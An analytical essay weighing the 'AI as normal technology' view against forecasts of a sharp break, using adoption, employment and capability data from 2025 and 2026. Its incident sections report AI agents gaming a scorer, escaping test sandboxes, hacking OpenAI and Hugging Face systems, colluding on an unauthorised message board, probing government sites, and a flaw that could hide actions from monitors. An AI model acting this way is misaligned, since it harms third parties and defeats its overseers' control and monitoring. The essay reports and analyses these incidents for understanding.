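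The First World War fits that argument fairly well, since Britain and France won and still ended it deep in debt. Angell may have overstated his case about conquest, because a ruthless occupier can take a great deal from an industrial country, as Germany did from France after 1940. But the outbreak of war in 1914 refuted a different claim, that war wouldn't happen because it would be bad for everyone. It would be a similar mistake to assume that nobody will build a dangerous AI because a disaster would hurt its builders too.

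### What the list can show

This record is a good reason to distrust anyone who is sure that disaster will come by a particular date. It is less clear whether it also counts against more cautious forecasts. Mueller complains that AI pessimists are cagier than Morgenthau was, because if they give a 10 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity within a decade, and it doesn't, they can claim to have been 90 percent right.

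A single outcome is weak evidence about whether a forecast of modest risk was right, but a long list of outcomes can test such forecasts. Suppose forecasters issued 20 independent warnings, each giving a 10 percent chance of disaster, and no disaster followed. The chance of that is about 12 percent if their figure was correct and 82 percent if the true risk was 1 percent each time, so the result is nearly seven times as likely under the lower figure. If the true risk had been 90 percent each time, 20 warnings without a disaster would be practically impossible. Real warnings are not independent, though, since many of the famous ones were about nuclear weapons. And nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction.

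The famous warnings are also not a random sample. Paul Ehrlich, who wrongly predicted mass famines, appeared on *The Tonight Show*, while few people have heard of Yandell Henderson, who correctly warned about leaded gasoline. People retell a dramatic failed prediction for decades, whereas a warning that leads to a ban soon seems like common sense. Philip Tetlock studied political experts' forecasts over roughly twenty years and found that the experts the media consulted most were less accurate than their lesser-known colleagues. A list of famous prophecies therefore probably exaggerates how often warnings fail, just as a list of ozone, lead and asbestos would exaggerate how often they are right.

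The record is a much weaker reason to dismiss the mechanism behind a prediction. A population can outgrow its food supply, as Ehrlich said, but he was wrong that farmers couldn't keep up. A long list of such failures justifies asking for better evidence at each step of an argument, but it doesn't show which step is false. The 1966 commission did better than its opponents because it checked how machines were affecting employment at the time and how quickly new ones were spreading. The equivalent for AI is to check what current systems can do and whether people can still control them.

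## What AI systems in use have shown so far

Researchers now have several years of data on chatbots and on AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Two groups interpret the data in nearly opposite ways. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society much as electricity did, over decades and under human control. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, expects a sharp break from the past. In that scenario, AI overtakes people within a few years.

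### The case for continuity

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) makes the fullest case for continuity with past technologies. It divides the path from laboratory to society into four stages: researchers invent methods, companies turn them into products, people adopt the products, and organisations slowly restructure around them. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can go, so a laboratory breakthrough shortens only the first.

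Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool from the software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which usually meant someone had already spotted the problem. Mistakes like this make hospitals and courts cautious. They also collected about 50 uses of software to make predictions about individuals, such as who will commit another crime, and found that most still rely on decades-old statistical methods.

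Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument about control on a distinction between intelligence and power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. Like Henrich, they attribute people's growing power to better tools and knowledge rather than innate intelligence. If AI is another tool, we should compare it with people who use AI, not with people working without it. They concede that in chess a person adds almost nothing to a good program. But they think few real tasks are like chess, and they predicted that AI would not clearly beat trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

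How much control people keep depends on how many tasks are like chess, because someone who can only approve a machine's moves is in charge in name only. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion had an early test in June 2026, when Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to tests of this kind because people often give to charity voluntarily. The objection is fair, so the result doesn't refute their prediction. But it casts doubt on their reason for making it, which was that human persuaders were already close to the limit of what is possible.

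Narayanan and Kapoor recommend controlling AI with methods from ordinary engineering, such as audits, automatic shut-offs and giving each program access only to what it needs. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of telling AI systems what to do and supervising them. Companies should want this control, because badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. For example, the cautious Waymo leads in self-driving cars, while Uber sold its self-driving unit and Cruise lost its licence. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that social media went differently, because its harms are hard to trace to a particular product. They leave out military AI, which is a serious gap, because armies have strong reasons to hand decisions to machines when a rival's machines could otherwise decide faster.

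A normal technology can still do harm. "AI as Normal Technology" lists inequality, mass surveillance and democratic decline among the likely problems, and compares them with the harsh working conditions of the Industrial Revolution. Someone could accept the paper's whole argument and still doubt that AI will improve most people's lives soon.

Five months later, Narayanan and Kapoor answered some misunderstandings of their view in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). They found it strange that many readers had adopted their view after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people. They expect slow effects even if AI itself improves quickly, so they don't count a single product, weak or impressive, as evidence for or against their view. They also pointed out that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate, so a reader can accept one without the other. In a footnote,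 they conceded that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

### The reply

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) predicted that AI would start to improve itself within two to ten years, and that the resulting systems would overcome the limits Narayanan and Kapoor rely on.

The Project's most practical objection is that the boldest users determine how quickly AI is adopted. A hospital might spend years deciding whether to buy a sepsis tool, but its doctors can consult ChatGPT right away without asking anyone. The Project cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that figures for doctors' use of AI often include tasks such as transcribing notes. In a survey by the American Medical Association, only about 12 percent of doctors said in 2024 that they asked a chatbot for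 a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent the year before. The two surveys used different questions, and neither can show how often a chatbot's answer changed a patient's treatment.

The Project also argues for looking at AI companies, governments and armies rather than ordinary firms. AI companies face little regulation and understand the product better than anyone, so their research could accelerate while most firms still ignored AI. This seems right, but the Project also expects the resulting superintelligence to overcome other obstacles, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape, and it has much less evidence for that.

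The two sides also disagree about how fast AI can learn from the real world. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, partly because companies couldn't let them learn by crashing. The Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay came from machines that needed too many examples, and better machines might need fewer. A reader who had taught people to ride motorcycles objected that learners may be reusing skills that evolution gave them, which a machine would have to learn from scratch.

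The AI Futures Project agrees that audits and shut-offs are useful while AI is roughly as capable as people. It compares the later stage, when AI is more capable, to espionage. A good password stops an ordinary thief, but an organisation facing a foreign intelligence service also has to know whether its staff are loyal. Likewise, a company that relies on AI to watch other AI needs some of its systems to be on its side.

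Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophe from misaligned AI a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could show this. The Project replies with an example from March 2020. The economist Tyler Cowen described "growthers", who extrapolated the spread of the new coronavirus, and "base-raters", who doubted the worst forecasts because the world rarely changes fast. The growthers were right, though the Project acknowledges that it could be accused of cherry-picking and mentions the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet, which came to nothing. The pandemic is still a good reminder that doubt about a danger is not evidence of safety.

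### What each side should expect to see

The two views have different implications for what we should observe:

| What to measure | If AI is normal technology | If a break is near |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the tasks AI can do | May rise quickly | Should rise quickly |
| Use by ordinary firms | Rises over decades | May be slow at first |
| Pace of research inside AI companies | Improves gradually | Keeps accelerating |
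| Control of AI agents | Fixes keep up with failures | Failures become harder to prevent |

Fast progress on tests and slow adoption by firms are compatible with both views. In an invented example, slow adoption in 2026 had a 90 percent chance if AI was normal technology and a 70 percent chance if a break was a few years away. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should, after seeing slow adoption, be only 56 percent confident that AI is normal technology. The pace of research inside AI companies and the companies' control over agents are more informative, but outsiders know less about both.

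### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of firms every two weeks whether they have used AI. The share that said yes rose from about 18 percent in November 2025 to 22 percent in July 2026, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). At that rate, about half a percentage point a month, half of firms would be using AI by early 2031. It could happen sooner, because new technologies often spread faster midway through adoption than at the start.

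Older figures from the survey are not comparable with current ones. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked about AI used "in producing goods or services". It now asks about AI used in any business function, which includes uses the old question missed, such as marketing. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* used responses to the old question to argue that adoption had stalled. It estimated that, weighted by employment, use had fallen by a percentage point to 11 percent.

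Large firms are more likely than small ones to use AI. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 37 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with less than 20 percent of those with four or fewer. The share was about 40 percent in the information sector and 14 percent in retail. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 57 percent of firms using AI used it in three or fewer functions, such as sales or IT.

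Other surveys give much higher numbers because they ask different people. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the 18 percent of firms with the roughly 41 percent of individuals who said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports on a Goldman Sachs survey of business owners who had attended the bank's business programme, so they are not a typical group. Of these owners, 86 percent used AI, but only 15 percent had fully integrated it into their main operations. Narayanan and Kapoor think the number of users is a poor measure because it doesn't show how much they use AI. Almost a year after OpenAI released its more powerful "thinking" models, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used them on a given day.

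Firms have predicted their own adoption well. At the start of 2025, about 9 percent planned to use AI within six months, and by the end of June about that share did, according to a Federal Reserve note (2026). The firms that Bonney and colleagues studied around the end of 2025 expected adoption to reach 22 percent within six months, and it roughly did. Forecasters, by contrast, kept underestimating how well AI would do on tests. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that a jump in AI's abilities doesn't quickly change how businesses use it.

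### Jobs and output

Most executives report little effect from AI so far. *Firm Data on AI* (2026), a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, surveyed executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 percent of the firms used AI, but more than 90 percent said it had not affected employment over the past three years, and 89 percent said it had not affected productivity. The executives used AI for an average of an hour and a half a week. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and reduce employment by 0.7 percent over the next three years.

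Bonney and colleagues found that only 2 percent of firms reported cutting jobs, while 66 percent used AI to help people with their tasks. However, employment tended to fall in firms that had built AI into more functions and invested in changing their operations. A need to save money, for example, might lead a firm both to use more AI and to cut jobs, so this is only weak evidence of what deeper use could bring.

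AI may already be making it harder for young workers to find jobs. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. This can be consistent with the managers' answers, because a firm can stop hiring graduates without dismissing anybody. But hiring can fall for several reasons, and it is hard to separate the effect of AI from the others.

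AI has changed daily work more in software than in any other industry, but even there much of the gain doesn't reach customers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but releases of finished software by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Someone still has to decide what to build, check that it works and find people who want it. This is a small-scale example of the bottleneck argument, and some of the best evidence for continuity, because programmers adopted AI early and enthusiastically.

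### How long a task AI can finish

The best-known measurements on the other side come from METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. METR times skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and uses those times to estimate the length of task a model completes half the time, called its 50 percent time horizon. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Its later *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) reports about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

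Since 2019, the horizon has doubled about every 196 days, a 3.6-fold increase each year. Since 2024, it has doubled every 89 days, a 17-fold increase each year. More recent estimates put the doubling time nearer four months, an eightfold increase each year. Someone who started from GPT-4 and assumed a doubling every 196 days would have predicted a horizon of about two and a half hours for February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. Progress on this kind of task does seem to have sped up from its earlier trend.

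METR warns that its estimates of horizons above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. In March 2026 it also corrected its method, which lowered the results for recent models by up to 20 percent. A model with a 12-hour horizon still fails half of the 12-hour tasks, a failure rate few employers would accept from a person. METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and a way to score the answer, and much real work has neither. Narayanan and Kapoor call the difference between what AI can do and what it can do dependably the "capability-reliability gap", and in early 2026 they published a follow-up on how to measure it.

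### How much AI research AI does

Research inside AI companies is a better test of Narayanan and Kapoor's view, since they admit that self-improving AI would count against it. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic wrote that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervise this work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures, and no outsider has confirmed them.

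Anthropic also reported that it had found no sustained doubling in its pace of AI development, which is consistent with Claude's share of the work. If Claude finished its 26 percent instantly and the other 74 percent took as long as before, research would go about 35 percent faster. To double the pace, AI would have to do half of the work instantly. The calculation is rough because Claude also helps people with the tasks it doesn't lead, but it shows how a rapid change in who does the work can have a modest effect on overall speed.

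If the share reached 90 percent, the same calculation would give a tenfold speed-up. It is unknown whether the share will get that high. The last tasks may be the hardest, and six months of one company's ratings are too little to extrapolate from. Cunningham and colleagues also estimated that AI's help was still too weak to keep progress accelerating by itself.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models with some of their safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI described these actions as misaligned with the tasks it had set.

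Two researchers from METR and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating what had happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be working separately, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly, it seems, to learn how the test's scoring program worked. In a short summary, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that the agents had found a way to cheat within four hours and then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it.

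OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July.

Defenders of the normal-technology view can say that tests are meant to expose this kind of behavior. Narayanan and Kapoor imagined a robot that steals paperclips because someone told it to fetch them quickly, and argued that its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important. OpenAI had not released the internal research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. Tighter limits on what the agents could access, which Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, might well have prevented the attack.

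But they also wrote that the risks of AI come mainly from its use in society rather than its development, and in this incident a model still in development harmed another company. The model also sought access it wasn't given in order to get a better score, not to have power for its own sake. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concluded that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last. That was a guess, and there have been several more warnings since.

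### Pauses and a shelved release

OpenAI responded by pausing some of its most advanced training and moving resources to safety, according to an August report, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). The pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

OpenAI paused training for a second time in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the news came hours after OpenAI disclosed that agents searching US government websites over the summer had done things nobody asked for. In one case, agents found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. The agencies found no sign that the agents had obtained anything secret.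 Transluce, a group that evaluates AI, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website, but OpenAI has not confirmed this.

In the same month, OpenAI shelved the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

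Critics of the trend-break view can fairly cite all this as an example of society responding. Jedlička complained that stories of gradual disempowerment leave out the ways people push back, and in this case a leading company gave up time and a product launch because of what it had found. The heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic have called for a slowdown. OpenAI told reporters that it expects to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

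But the response has been mostly voluntary and short. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after it stopped, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. President Donald Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China. Kulveit and colleagues gave this kind of competition as one of their main reasons for expecting restraint to fail.

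During the September pause, OpenAI used teams of agents to test its own defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their restricted environments, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired these flaws and said it had found no route that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitoring. Around the same time, METR and Redwood Research published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year, which had found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). OpenAI said it had fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

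So far, people have found the failures and repaired them, as the normal-technology view predicts, but they have had to keep making repairs because the agents kept finding new ways to escape. In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that controlling AI without first aligning it didn't seem particularly hard. The events of 2026 make that claim difficult to defend, but they don't show that such control is impossible.

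### Which of the 2023 cruxes this affects

The incidents relate most directly to the key question of whether AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid deactivation without human help, which remains open. Agents that get into another company's systems have acquired a kind of resource. The incidents are weaker evidence about avoiding deactivation, since OpenAI was able to halt its training and tests afterwards.

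The pauses are part of the public and political response to AI, which had led three concerned participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study to lower their forecasts. By the same reasoning, OpenAI's caution might now be reassuring and Trump's answer alarming. The progress in coding matters less than its publicity suggests, because the median participant in both groups had said that successful apps written by AI wouldn't change their forecast. A rise from 18 to 22 percent in the share of American firms using AI barely changes the chance of a year with 15 percent growth before 2070.

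### Why a few years of data can't settle it

The changed-conditions reply is about AI that does most jobs better than people and that people can no longer check. Current systems beat experts at some tasks, but firms still need staff, and investigators could still read the agents' messages and work out what they were doing. Data from this period can't show directly what happens once firms don't need staff and people can't check what AI is doing. Similarly, a survey of English horses in 1890 would have found more of them at work than ever, even though engines later replaced most of them.

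Some of the most reassuring findings are also what a pessimist would predict for this stage. For example, steady employment in 2026 is equally consistent with permanent prosperity and with the late wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model. The employment figures are still evidence against the claim that the collapse has already begun.

Evidence about control is also limited because it includes only the failures somebody notices. Since July, OpenAI has been reviewing what its models did, and it has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A company that looked less carefully would have reported fewer incidents and appeared safer. As AI gets better at hiding what it does, a year with few reported incidents could mean that the defences work or that the monitoring is missing failures, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which.

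More time will help answer some of these questions. The AI Futures Project forecasts self-improving AI between about 2027 and 2035, so if none exists by the end of 2035, the Project will have been wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor told its members that they expected 2027 to look much like 2025, but they decline to describe 2035 or 2045 because they think such forecasts make sense only to people who already expect superintelligence. This makes their view harder to refute than the Project's. The clearest test they have accepted is whether AI learns to improve itself, and AI companies will know the result before anyone else.
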